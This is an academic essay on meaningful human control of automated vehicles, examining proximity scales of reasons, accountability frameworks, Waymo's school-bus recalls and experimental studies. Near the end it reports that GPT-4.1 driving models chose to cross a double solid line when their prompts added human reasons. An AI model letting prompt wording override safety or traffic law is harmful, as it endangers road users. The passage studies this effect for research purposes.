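The 2023 procedure uses the zebra-crossing pyramid, which ranks groups of people instead of single reasons: pedestrians at level 1, drivers at level 2, designers at level 3 and the road authority at level 4. The traffic system as a whole should respond to the lowest level that responds to the reasons of the levels above it, counting only those higher levels that themselves respond to the levels above them. If a group does not respond to the reasons of the groups above it, the system therefore need not respond to that group, and lower groups can qualify without responding to it.

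Suppose a pedestrian lawfully steps onto the crossing. Her reasons fit those of law-abiding drivers, the designers and the road authority, so the system responds to her, and both automated and human-driven cars stop.

Now suppose a driver does not want to stop. He is one level above the pedestrian, and if his wishes counted, they would veto hers. But he is defying the road authority, so his level does not count. The pedestrian remains the lowest qualifying agent, so the car does not let him take manual control and stops for her.

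In the third case, a pedestrian stands on the crossing to hold up traffic, knowing that automated cars will not hit her. This time her reasons are the ones that conflict with the road authority's, so the system responds to the drivers at level 2. They are allowed to honk, take over and drive carefully round her, or leave the car to its programmed behaviour. They are not allowed to run her over, because the authority's concern for safety still limits their options.

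Mecacci and colleagues admit that placing pedestrians below drivers is "just a normative decision", not a measure of proximity. They defend it by arguing that pedestrians suffer more from any lack of control. In these three cases, though, the cars would behave the same way if drivers were at level 1 and pedestrians at level 2, because the road authority's rules already determine who is in the right.

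The ranking matters when no law settles a conflict, and there it may have the opposite of its intended effect. Suppose a pedestrian wants to cross where there is no zebra crossing and no law determines who goes first. An approaching driver would prefer not to stop. He complies with the designers and the road authority, so his level counts, and the pedestrian's wish to cross first conflicts with his. Under the rule, the system therefore responds to him instead of her. Pedestrians are at the bottom of the pyramid, which gives them the first claim on the system, but any law-abiding group above them can override that claim. The road authority could prevent this by requiring drivers to give way to vulnerable people, but pedestrians would then be protected by that requirement rather than by their place in the pyramid.

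Mecacci and colleagues consider a different objection, that pedestrians always have an interest in slower traffic, so drivers would never gain any freedom. They reply that everyone values other things besides safety, and that a sensible compromise might allow some speeding where the risk is low. But drivers who break the speed limit are out of line with level 4, so the rule would not support them unless the road authority had already weighed freedom against safety and allowed the speeding.

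### Crossing a solid line to avoid a collision

Mecacci and colleagues accept that some illegal manoeuvres are justified, such as swerving over a solid line to avoid a collision. Suppose a driver comes round a bend and finds someone lying in her lane. She cannot brake in time, the opposite lane is empty, and she intends to swerve into it across a solid line. The law against crossing the line is more distant than her intention, and the value of human life is more distant than that law. Her intention conflicts with the law, and the law conflicts with the value of life because obeying it would kill someone.

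The two-rule algorithm's recommendation depends on whether an overridden reason can still veto others. Rule 1, read literally, gives every more distal reason a veto, even if that reason has been overridden. The table compares this reading with one on which overridden reasons lose their veto.

| Reason, from most to least distant | Overridden reasons keep their veto | Overridden reasons lose their veto |
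|---|---|---|
| Value of human life | Stands | Stands |
| Law on solid lines | Falls to the value of life | Falls to the value of life |
| Driver's intention to swerve | Falls to the law | Stands |
| **What the car responds to** | The value of life alone | The driver's intention |

On the literal reading, the car might still swerve, since nothing else would save the person in the road. But it would have to reject the driver's steering and then make the same movement itself. It is also unclear how the value of life could make the car swerve. According to the 2019 paper, complex reasons affect behaviour only through more proximal ones, and the algorithm has removed the proximal reason that would have led the car to save a life.

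If an overridden reason can no longer override others, the algorithm has to start with the most distant reason and work towards the nearest. The value of life stands because no reason is more distant. It overrides the law, which was the only reason against the intention to swerve, so that intention stands too. Logicians call this reinstatement, where an argument regains its force because the argument against it has been defeated. Reinstatement gives the right result here, but Mecacci and Santoni de Sio would have to add it to their rules.

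The 2023 rule contains something close to this addition, because a level that is not aligned with the levels above it loses its veto. This is why the unwilling driver has no veto over the pedestrian. But the rule as it stands does not solve the problem of the solid line, because it compares groups of people. The road authority at level 4 is responsible for the line, and Mecacci and colleagues also assign important social values, such as safety, to level 4. The conflict is therefore within a single level, where the rule has nothing to compare.

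We could add a fifth level for society and its values. The authority's ban on crossing the line would then conflict with the level above, so the authority would lose its veto and the driver could swerve. But the rule accepts or rejects whole levels, so the authority would also lose its veto over everything else, including her speed. The wording works only if we apply it to one reason at a time.

Even then, a system of vetoes would capture only part of what justifies breaking a traffic law. Mecacci and colleagues set three conditions for human drivers. Breaking the law must be necessary to avoid a substantial risk, the violation must be no more serious than the risk requires, and the driver must be able and willing to explain herself to a public institution, such as a court. Vetoes handle necessity well. If the driver could have braked in time, the law would not have conflicted with the value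 of life and would have kept its veto. But once the law has lost its veto, the rule gives no reason to prefer a narrow swerve to a wide one, so it handles proportion badly. And no ordering of reasons can ensure that somebody answers for the decision afterwards.

### Ranking by importance instead of distance

Almost everyone would agree that a life matters more than a road marking. But freedom, comfort and clean air are social values too, and if any value more distant than a law could override it, drivers could justify breaking most traffic laws. The scale alone does not distinguish a driver's convenience from danger to life. Raz's concept of exclusionary reasons offers a way to do so, since a solid line might exclude convenience from consideration without excluding danger to life.

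The question also matters in more ordinary cases. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, interviewed 18 experts on automated vehicles about a car stuck behind a cyclist. The cyclist is riding at half the car's speed, the passenger has an important meeting, and the opposite lane is empty, but a double yellow line forbids overtaking. The interviewers mainly asked what the car would do, though some experts also volunteered what it should do. Several thought it should overtake, for reasons that included traffic flow, emissions and the cyclist's discomfort at having a car close behind. Only one, a specialist in the legal aspects of automated vehicles, said outright that it should stay behind.

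Under the two-rule algorithm, the law vetoes the passenger's wish to arrive on time, so the car stays behind the line. If overridden reasons lose their veto, whether the car crosses depends on how we classify the experts' reasons. If we treat them as the cyclist's own wish to be rid of the car, they are proximal and cannot override the law, so the car stays. If we treat them as concern for cyclists' comfort as a social value, they are distal and may override the law, in which case the car would cross.

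Suryana and colleagues found that the experts they interviewed treated safety as non-negotiable and obedience to the law as conditional. They conclude that fixed hierarchies of reasons would be difficult to implement. The interviews are weak evidence of what the public wants, since the researchers recruited the experts through professional networks and referrals. Experts also have no more authority than manufacturers to exempt cars from the law. But the interviews suggest that people who think professionally about such cars rank reasons by how much they matter in the situation, and pay little attention to how distant the reasons are.

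Engineers have developed rankings of this kind independently of the proximity scale. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) surveys several, including the "rulebook" of Andrea Censi and colleagues, which orders rules by priority. Ethical requirements, such as not harming pedestrians, rank above traffic law, which ranks above cultural conventions, such as merging in turn. The rulebook places these conventions below the law because they matter less, whereas on the proximity scale an unwritten convention shared by a whole society would be near the distal end, alongside the laws or beyond them.

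A rulebook also avoids the puzzle about overridden reasons, because it can compare whole courses of action. The car should swerve because that breaks only the rule about the line, whereas staying in the lane breaks the more important rule against harming people. We don't have to work out which reasons can still rule out an action. We could rewrite the two-rule algorithm in this way, using the driver's intentions to choose between courses of action that serve the weightier reasons equally well. Lucy could still drive herself home, and her car would still avoid the wreck. But we would have to rank the reasons by importance, and the scale does not provide that ranking.

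Another solution is to write the exceptions into the law's formal version. Manas and colleagues describe a system whose base rule forbids crossing a solid line, while a further layer permits crossing it with caution to pass a stalled vehicle. The manoeuvre then no longer conflicts with the law. The system can also record that a legal exception covered the manoeuvre, which helps with accountability. However, this approach only works if somebody has thought of the exceptions beforehand.

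Another option is to score reasons instead of ranking them strictly. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025) scores how well a car serves the reasons of the driver, the cyclist and the policymaker throughout a trip. In a simulation, the car reached its goal in 35 seconds when it stayed behind a cyclist and in 18 seconds when it overtook. The policymaker's score fell while the overtaking car was in the wrong lane and recovered after the car returned to its own. With scores, a brief violation can count as less serious than a long one, which is not possible with a veto. But enough convenience can then outweigh the law, and whoever sets the scores and their thresholds decides how much is enough.

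### How much the authors leave open

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio can accept much of this criticism, because they present the two rules only as an illustration and allow for policies that put some proximal reasons first to protect individual freedom. They are "not necessarily campaigning" for cars like John's. They think reasonable people and policy-makers may disagree about which reasons a system should track, since this is a normative question. Mecacci and colleagues likewise call their rule only an example and say that the theory of meaningful human control does not determine which values should come first.

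This reply protects the scale, but if the scale is compatible both with a policy that favours distal reasons and with one that favours proximal reasons, it supports neither. Reversing the order would not produce a good libertarian policy either. If the most proximal reason always won, John could drive on, but Lucy would hit the wreck. The word "some" in Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's description of the alternative is therefore important, because someone who wants John to be free and Lucy to be safe has to specify *which* proximal reasons take priority, perhaps those of a driver who knows the relevant facts.

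Mecacci and colleagues' rule is neutral, as they claim, about the content of people's values, but not about who has final authority. The road authority sits at the top of their pyramid, and a group that defies it loses control. This is easy to defend where the authority is accountable to the public, and Mecacci and colleagues do object to manufacturers who would take over the legislator's role. But a town might set traffic rules that favor commuters over pedestrians. Pedestrians have no way to object within the pyramid, so they would have to do so through politics.

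### Whether machines can recognise a conflict

Both procedures assume that something in the system can tell when reasons conflict. One objection is that machines may lack the intelligence to do this. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio reply that people in the system can recognise a conflict, or designers can build in a response beforehand. Mecacci and colleagues add that a well-arranged environment and clever physical constraints could achieve much without human-level AI.

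The reply is convincing for conflicts that are common or slow. A traffic light settles thousands of conflicts a day between drivers and pedestrians with no ability to interpret them. But physical constraints are inflexible. Replacing the solid line with a kerb would stop drivers from overtaking, but also from swerving to save a life. A person in a control room could consider the exception, but not in the second or two available. The car itself has to handle such conflicts, either with a response its designers prepared or with some ability to interpret the situation.

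Machines have become much better at this since 2019. Manas and colleagues describe a system that looks up local traffic laws and has a language model interpret them. When the car approaches a school bus with flashing lights, the system retrieves the relevant law and the model infers that the car should stop. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) trains a language model to connect traffic situations with the laws that apply to them, and then derives requirements for choosing a route, planning manoeuvres and controlling the car. The claim that machines cannot connect a law with a situation at all is no longer plausible.

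The objection now is more about reliability. Manas and colleagues warn that language models may invent rules, misread exceptions or reach inconsistent conclusions, and that nobody can yet formally verify their legal reasoning. Instructions also affect how a model resolves a conflict. In *CARE-Drive*, for example, the models never crossed a solid line to pass a cyclist unless their prompt included human reasons. Because a model may interpret rules in a prompt ambiguously, *SanDRA* (2025) checks its driving decisions against traffic rules written in formal logic. For instance, it turns the German rule on safe distances into a formula for the gap a car needs to stop if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. Such a check can establish that a manoeuvre breaks a rule but not that the rule should give way, so a strict check on solid lines would reject the life-saving swerve unless somebody had written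 in the exception.

Driverless cars on the road still have trouble with simpler cases. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the American road safety regulator opened a recall query into 2,895 robotaxis operated by Alphabet's Waymo. According to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026), the regulator wants to know whether an earlier software fix worked, because reports of the cars illegally passing stopped school buses had continued. These cases involve no deep conflict of reasons, since the law is clear and the passenger's wish to get on with the trip doesn't justify breaking it.

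Later that month Waymo recalled its robotaxis because of how they handled closed motorway lanes and junctions where people direct traffic by hand. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, explains that police sometimes need drivers to ignore the posted rules and follow an officer's instructions. An officer who waves a car through a red light has a proximal reason, and the law on red lights is more distal, so the two-rule algorithm would keep the car waiting. The car should obey the officer, because traffic law gives such instructions priority over the lights. A car therefore needs information about which rules take priority over others, regardless of their distance. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's reply relies on someone in the system recognising and resolving the conflict, as the officer does here, but that helps only if the car can recognise the officer and interpret the signal.

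## Whether one ordered line fits a whole traffic system

When an officer waves a car through a red light, the officer influences the car's movement, and so do the lawmakers who gave such signals priority and the engineers who wrote the software to recognise them. The case for putting their reasons on one line is that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio rank reasons by how closely they influence a given piece of behaviour, so they do not need one order for everything that happens on the road.

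### One line for each piece of behaviour

A driverless taxi might take the ring road and then brake in a queue. The passenger's wish to reach the station is close to the choice of the ring road, because it largely determines that choice, but it has little to do with the braking. An engineer's rule about following distances is very close to the braking and has no influence on the route. Each behaviour has its own ordered line of reasons, and the two lines need not contain the same reasons.

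People in a traffic system therefore have no fixed position on the scale. A road authority technician who keeps a light red for five seconds longer is close to the light's behavior but further from that of the waiting cars.

This defence is impractical because a manufacturer cannot draw a new line for each of the thousands of things a car does. In practice, people use the published diagrams, in which drivers are always near and society is always far. Several chains of influence can also lead to one behaviour, as when a car slows down both for a red light and for the car in front. A partial order would fit these chains better than a line.

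### Layers for vehicles and roads

In their 2024 chapter, Calvert and colleagues expanded the scale into the Integrated System Proximity framework. They thought earlier work had focused on people and neglected the vehicle, the infrastructure and the surrounding traffic.

Experience with other kinds of transport supports them. In 2018 there were 64 fully automated metros in 42 cities, and Calvert and colleagues know of no major accident on them caused mainly by a failure of the automation. They credit separate tracks, platform doors and central control rooms, so much of the control lies outside the trains. The two Boeing Max crashes of 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. In the first, the pilots did not know that a new automatic control system was on board, so someone who looked only at the people nearest the controls would have missed the cause.

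The framework has three layers, for people, vehicles and infrastructure. Each layer has a row of reasons and a row of "system control components", and both rows run from distal to proximal. In the original diagram, the second row was labelled "human agents", which does not fit non-human components such as traffic lights. The table shows roughly the two ends of each layer.

| Layer | Distal reasons | Proximal reasons | Distal components | Proximal components |
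|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Values and norms | Intentions | Society | Drivers and passengers |
| Vehicles | Vehicle law, permitted driving conditions | Goals and limits of the control software | Automated driving system, wireless links | Driver assistance |
| Infrastructure | Road design | Goals and limits of digital road systems | Traffic management centres | Traffic lights, signs, road markings |

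The reasons in the two new layers still come from people. In their white paper, Calvert and colleagues give the example of a car whose sensors work badly in poor light. Its designers can limit automated driving to daylight, and a legislature can forbid it in other conditions. Both measures serve the ordinary human reason of not hurting anyone.

The original scale dealt only with tracking, which concerns whether each component, such as a traffic light or a braking system, works as people's reasons require. The framework also includes tracing, which means identifying the knowledgeable people who can shape the reasons built into the vehicle and the road. A policy-maker may shape these reasons by changing the law, and a driver by taking the wheel when the automation cannot cope.

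Some components are hard to place. The framework puts driver assistance closer to the car's behaviour than it puts the automated driving system, even though the automated system steers the car from moment to moment. Elsewhere in the same chapter, Calvert and colleagues call the automated driving system a proximal agent, alongside the driver. Both descriptions are defensible because engineers write the system's software long before the trip, but it runs during it.

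Traffic management centres raise the same difficulty. The white paper describes a car that cannot pass double-parked vehicles without crossing a solid line. The car's safety settings hold it there until the centre permits it to cross. The centre is at the distal end of its layer, yet its permission takes effect at once and lifts a restriction the designers imposed.

Calvert and colleagues admit that the position of some components is "open to discussion" and say that a component's exact location is not critical to its role. This is reasonable, but it weakens the case for a single ordered line. If a traffic centre could move along the scale without changing what it does, the useful information is in its connections to the car and to the people who run it.

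### Updating and feedback

Calvert and colleagues also recognise that the framework is a static picture of a changing system, so they add a process diagram. At the centre is a car controlled by a driver, an automated driving system or both. Vehicle designers, regulators and society surround it. Some arrows represent design work, policy and public pressure, while others represent feedback from what happens on the road.

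The diagram includes two kinds of updating. In implicit proximal updating, a driver or a learning system improves through experience, for instance by keeping a longer distance after a near miss. In explicit distal updating, someone outside the car deliberately changes its software or trains its driver. In one experiment that Calvert and colleagues cite, drivers who had only an operating manual took almost ten times longer to give driving their full attention than drivers with special training.

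Other combinations are possible. A driver who switches on a speed limiter makes an explicit, proximal change. A road authority that rebuilds a junction to save money may improve control unintentionally, which would be an implicit, distal change. The diagram omits both because designers cannot rely on them.

Calvert and colleagues offer designers a formula, Reasons(driving system) → Reasons(human) + *b*, where *b* is a safety buffer for any mismatch between the two. The buffer might be extra time for a handover, or a request that the passenger confirm a manoeuvre. The formula is only a sketch, since time can't literally be added to a reason, but designers who are unsure what people want should leave room for error.

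One of the chapter's three cases shows why the arrows matter. From the end of 2020, people could play video games on the central screen of a moving Tesla. The company said the games were for passengers, but drivers could also play them in automated mode, when they had to monitor the car. In late 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, opened an investigation into more than half a million cars, and within about a week Tesla locked the games in moving cars. In the same year Mercedes-Benz discovered that some of its cars could show television and internet programmes while moving, reported this to NHTSA and changed the system.

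Both companies made the same kind of explicit distal update. At Mercedes-Benz the information went straight to the designers, who acted on it, while Tesla's update took media coverage, public pressure and a federal investigation. One ordered line would put the designers of both companies in the same place. The process diagram distinguishes the two routes, which matters for judging whether a company would have corrected the fault by itself.

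In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) generalises this diagram to any autonomous system. He groups its parts into three levels. The closest level contains the technology, its user and any remote controller. The middle level contains designers, user training and the immediate surroundings, and the most distant contains government, regulators and society. Society can put pressure on regulators, designers or users, so its influence need not pass through every level.

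Calvert describes a remote controller as "on the boundary between proximal and distal influence" but puts remote controllers in the closest level because they can directly affect what the technology does. By the same argument, a pedestrian who steps in front of a car should be in that level too. Yet Calvert places other road users in the surroundings, at the same level as the designers. Mecacci and colleagues had treated pedestrians as about as proximal as drivers.

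Another solution is to use two dimensions. Calvert reviews a framework for autonomous weapons by Ilse Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Virginia Dignum, which has layers for the technology, the activities of the people who work with it, and governance. The framework divides each layer into the time before, during and after deployment. An engineer's work before a launch and her work after an incident are then in the same layer but different periods, so her distance from the technology does not depend on when she acts.

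### Layered control in safety engineering

Safety researchers faced a similar problem long before robotaxis existed. In 1997 the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen described the control of hazardous work as a hierarchy of six levels: government, regulators and associations, company, management, staff, and the work itself. Laws, policies and plans pass down, and reports of what happened pass back up. If the reports stop at middle management, directors and officials keep making rules for a workplace they no longer understand.

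Rasmussen's hierarchy is also an ordered line, so order alone is not the problem. Rasmussen added feedback from lower levels to higher ones, without which a higher level can issue instructions but cannot tell whether they work. The proximity scale lacks this feedback, since influence on it runs only towards the car.

He also considered chains that run side by side. One of his examples is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized outside Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open. Different people had made decisions about the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo, the passengers and the timetable. Their decisions made sense locally, but nobody could see how they would combine. Knowing whether the harbour's designer was more distal than the person who set the timetable would not help to explain the accident.

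Nancy Leveson, an American engineer who built on Rasmussen's work, treats accidents as failures of control. She represents a system as a control structure in which each controller sends commands or constraints to the level below and receives feedback from it. A controller can be an official, a company or a computer. It bases its actions on a model of the process it controls, and if that model is wrong, an accident can happen even though every component works as intended. Two controllers may also act on the same process and interfere with each other.

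Leveson's structures typically have one branch for developing a system and another for operating it, so a company that does both appears in both. It may restrict where its cars drive this afternoon and redesign their software over the next month. Problem reports pass from operations to development, and new software passes back. On a line, we have to either put the company in one place or split it into several agents and lose the fact that one management directs them all.

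Neither model can simply replace the proximity scale, because neither is about whose reasons deserve a response. Leveson starts from the safety constraints a system must meet, and she thinks looking for someone to blame gets in the way of learning from accidents. A passenger's wish to stop at the pub would hardly feature in her analysis. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio care about such wishes and want to know who is responsible.

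### Waymo's robotaxis and stopped school buses

In the United States, traffic generally has to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo robotaxi in Georgia failed to do this properly. According to NHTSA, the car stopped at first, but then drove round the front of the bus, close to students getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side. The car had no safety operator on board.

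Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form a manufacturer uses to notify the regulator of a recall. The company had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. This feature had caused no such trouble until a software release dated 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. While a car was waiting for a school bus, the software could now calculate that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. It would then move the car out of the way by driving past the school bus while its lights were still flashing.

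Waymo noticed an early case on 22 September through its own monitoring, and its engineers identified the cause in October. On 30 October a company committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next regular release, and the cars received it between 5 and 17 November. Under the new software, clearing the way no longer took priority over waiting for the bus. On 2 December Waymo's Safety Board decided to formally recall 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the correction. NHTSA's form lists 12 police citations related to the fault and no collisions.

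Waymo thought the correction was sufficient. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company would not suspend service in school districts, although authorities in Texas had asked it to.

The best-documented passing happened after the correction, in Austin on the morning of 12 January 2026. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, an empty Waymo car stopped for an oncoming school bus and sent a remote assistance worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five ordinary passenger vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

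The matter is still open. According to International Business Times, most of the incidents behind NHTSA's November 2026 query came after Waymo had finished installing the correction. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* describes another passing in Austin on 25 March. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because a citation requires someone to record the passing and the police to act on it. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Phil Koopman expects the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months.

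### Placing the people on the line

The table shows where the original scale suggests each party belongs for one piece of behaviour, the car moving off past the bus on 12 January.

| Party | Contribution | Likely place | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | None, because the car was empty | Proximal | Nobody occupies the place |
| Remote worker | The answer "No" | Proximal | The answer concerned a fact and may not express a wish that the car should pass |
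| Software team | Rules for waiting and for clearing the way | No fixed place | An update can change which rule prevails |
| Company | Decisions about software, service areas and remote assistance | Distal | It acts at several distances |
| School district | The signals on the bus, and complaints about earlier passings | Both ends | One body has two places |
| Regulator | Investigation and oversight of the recall | Distal | It acts on later behaviour, through the company |
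| Texas statute | The duty to stop and remain stopped | Distal | It depends on the software and the worker's answer |

The car immediately followed the answer of the remote worker, the person closest to its movement, but it may not have tracked the worker's reason. The worker may have wanted the car to obey the law and misjudged the picture. If so, the car acted against the worker's reason by following the answer. The NTSB has not yet explained the mistake. Leveson's model fits this part of the case better because it represents false information reaching a controller, whereas the proximity scale represents only reasons.

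The school district appears at both ends of the line. It operates the bus, whose lights and stop arms signaled traffic to stop at that moment, and it had also complained about earlier passings. The original scale allows this because it ranks reasons, but diagrams that give each kind of agent one place cannot show both positions.

Complaints about the cars also took more than one route. According to Education Week (2026), the school districts in Austin and Atlanta reported violations to the local police, who cited Waymo. Austin's records also reached NHTSA. *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures* (Wessling, 2025) recounts that an Atlanta television station broadcast a video of a robotaxi passing a school bus a month before the federal investigation began. Waymo also had its own monitoring. Rasmussen and Leveson would have drawn these parallel routes as feedback,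 since they led from the car towards people who could change the software.

The August 2025 release is a bigger problem for the line. It changed how the software predicted other vehicles' behaviour, and as a result, a reason that had not previously made cars pass stopped school buses now did. The statute, Waymo's wish to keep its cars out of the way of buses, and everyone's distance from the road all stayed the same. The November correction was meant to put the duty to wait first again.

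A defender of the scale can reply that we should draw a new line after each release, since the behaviour has changed. That is fair, but somebody must first discover which reasons the new software responds to. Waymo's engineers had to analyse the incidents to find out, and nobody could have worked this out from a list of agents ordered by distance. We can use the line to record what such an analysis finds, but it is little help in doing the analysis.

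Calvert and colleagues define explicit distal updating as an improvement in meaningful human control, which leaves out updates that reduce it. The August release came deliberately from outside the car, as such an update should, but it made the cars respond less well to the law. An account of control over software needs a term for updates that reduce control and a way for people to notice them.

### Explaining a movement and finding who could change it

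Within one trip and one version of the software, a line can be a fair simplification. A passenger wants to reach the airport, so the car takes the motorway and changes lanes to stay on it. Each reason acts through a nearer one, and leaving out the regulator does no harm. The line is also a reminder to look beyond the person in the car. In the 2016 Tesla crash, for example, it drew attention to the driver's plan to arrive safely as well as his lack of commands.

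The scale becomes misleading when people mistake nearness for control. Calvert and colleagues cite research in which drivers needed between 2 and 26 seconds to take over from the automation. A driver who needs close to 26 seconds is at the proximal end of the scale but cannot influence what the car does in an emergency. Waymo's committee was far from any particular bus, yet it changed the behaviour of about 3,000 cars in under three weeks.

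Distance also does not show what a distant party could have done sooner. In a separate recall in 2026, over construction zones, Waymo restricted its cars' motorway driving while it looked for the cause. According to NHTSA's form for that recall, Waymo began introducing new software on 16 June and resuming motorway driving on 25 June. Such a restriction is distal in the Integrated System Proximity framework because it concerns the conditions in which a car may drive, but it can take effect before anyone has found the fault. The authorities in Texas had asked for a similar restriction around schools, but Waymo chose to rely on its software correction.

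That choice matters in judging the company's responsibility for the January passing, whatever the final verdict. It does not appear on a line of the reasons the car responded to, because such a line omits options that someone declined. An investigator would do better to start with a diagram like Leveson's or Calvert's, which shows who could restrict or correct the cars and what information reached them. She could then use the proximity scale for the narrower question of which of these people's reasons the car was responding to when it drove past the bus.

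## What studies of drivers and driving software have tested

Researchers can find out whose reasons a car responds to by changing one person's reason and seeing whether the car behaves differently. Few studies have done this. In most, researchers have asked people how well a car's behaviour suited them, or have written the reasons into software themselves. Much of the work comes from Delft University of Technology, and much of it involves a car stuck behind a cyclist on a road with a solid centre line.

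### Early work and the Tesla interviews

In 2020 Calvert and Mecacci simulated an automated car learning to overtake a cyclist, a tactical task in Michon's terms. In the Delft dissertation *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, Suryana (2026) objects that such models are hypothetical. They assume how reasons translate into driving instead of measuring it, and nobody had built Calvert and Mecacci's model into the control software engineers normally use.

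Santoni de Sio and colleagues concluded from two questionnaires, with 103 and 120 participants, that drivers' intentions often differ from their behaviour. This finding concerns drivers' own reasons, which are at the near end of the scale. It is a problem for engineers who want a car to learn its driver's intentions by observing her. If a driver intends to keep a generous distance from the car ahead but habitually drives too close, a car that copies her would track her habit instead of her intention.

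*User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 103 people who were testing Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" Beta, a level 2 system. The interviews came from an earlier project, and 99 transcripts were usable. A program searched them for passages in which words like "brake" appeared near words like "safe" or "trust". The researchers then judged whether the car in each passage had done what the driver expected. They considered only drivers' tactical and operational reasons, such as wanting a smooth lane change.

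Drivers described feeling unsafe in 37 passages, and in every one the researchers judged that the car had not tracked the driver's reasons. Drivers described feeling safe in 54 passages, and the researchers judged that the car had tracked their reasons in 41 of these. This match is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers took both the feeling and the tracking from the same remarks. A complaint that the car braked too late, for example, would indicate both that the driver felt unsafe and that the car had not tracked the driver's reasons.

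The 13 exceptions are more informative. One driver felt safe because he kept his foot near the pedal and could override sudden braking. Another was surprised when the car moved into a lane that did not look faster, then impressed ten seconds later when it proved faster. The researchers counted this as a failure to track his reasons. On the original scale, it could equally count as a success, because the car did not do what he would have done at that moment but helped him make good progress, which he presumably wanted. A study limited to tactical and operational reasons cannot capture that difference.

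### Scoring the driver, the cyclist and the policymaker

In 2025 Suryana and four co-authors published two methods for building several people's reasons into a car's choice of manoeuvre. The first is the supervision framework that scores how well a car serves a driver, a cyclist and a policymaker. Suryana gives the mathematics in the dissertation. A planner finds a path, and a controller chooses the steering and acceleration that follow it at the lowest cost. The supervisor adds a condition for each person *i*:

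R<sub>i</sub>(x, u) ≥ τ<sub>i</sub>

Here R<sub>i</sub> is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the car's state *x* and control inputs *u* serve that person's reason, and τ<sub>i</sub> is the lowest acceptable score. If anyone's score falls below their τ<sub>i</sub>, the supervisor requests a new plan.

Each score stays at 1 until the car passes some limit, and then falls exponentially:

R = e<sup>−k × excess</sup>

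The excess is how many metres the car has strayed over the centre line for the policymaker, and how many seconds it has stayed close behind the cyclist after the driver's patience ran out for the driver. The cyclist's score multiplies two such terms, one for how many metres too close the car is and one for how many seconds too long it has stayed close. The dissertation prints the cyclist's distance term with the opposite sign, but that would produce scores above 1. The constant *k* was 0.2 throughout.

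Suppose the car has followed a cyclist for 20 seconds at a distance of 9 metres. The cyclist wants a gap of 10 metres and tolerates close following for 10 seconds, while the driver tolerates it for 15. The minimum score is 0.5 for everyone. These figures are illustrative, though the two time limits match thresholds that Suryana and others later used.

| Person | Still behind after 20 seconds | Well past the cyclist, 2 metres over the line |
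|---|---|---|
| Driver | 0.37 | 1 |
| Cyclist | 0.11 | 1 |
| Policymaker | 1 | 0.67 |

While the car stays behind the cyclist, the driver's and the cyclist's scores are too low, so the supervisor asks for a new plan. If the new plan is to overtake, the policymaker's score drops but stays above the minimum, and it returns to 1 once the car is back in its lane. The supervisor would so accept this part of the manoeuvre, although it breaks the law. While the car is alongside the cyclist, the result also depends on how much room the car leaves.

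The car's behaviour depends heavily on the constants. With *k* at 0.2 throughout, a metre over the line lowers the policymaker's score by as much as one second of excess waiting lowers the driver's. With a minimum score of 0.5, the car could go almost 3.5 metres over the line before the policymaker's score triggered a new plan. Suryana notes that engineers can adjust the constants, but someone then has to decide how many seconds of a driver's waiting should count as much as a metre over the line.

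Field research supports the formulas' use of distance and following time to represent a cyclist's comfort. To support the exponential shape, Suryana cites Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's work on how people weigh probabilities, but that work does not show how quickly a cyclist's comfort declines.

The second method compares complete paths before the car follows one. It scores each path against each person's reasons, combines the scores using weights, and accounts for the balance between people. Suryana describes it as a way to evaluate candidate paths, not as full real-time control.

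Both methods cover more than the driver, an advance on the Tesla study. But the supervision formulas leave out how far a reason is from the car's behaviour. The researchers also represent the policymaker's reason with their own formula for staying in lane. The simulation can show that a car responds to this formula, but not that it would respond if a real road authority changed its mind.

### Giving reasons to a language model

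*CARE-Drive* comes closer to the test that tracking requires, because the researchers changed what they told a driving model and recorded whether its decision changed. They used three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Each version received a picture of the road, a list of speeds and distances, and an instruction to decide what an automated car should do after 24 seconds behind a cyclist. No other traffic was nearby, but a double solid line prohibited overtaking.

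Some prompts also contained a set of human reasons from interviews with experts, in 13 categories that included safety, legality, efficiency, comfort and fairness. Some prompts had instructions for the model to reason step by step or to compare the two options as separate branches. The table shows how often each version chose to overtake in 30 runs.

| Prompt | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano |
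|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Task and human reasons | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| The same, with step-by-step reasoning | 30 | 28 | 8 |
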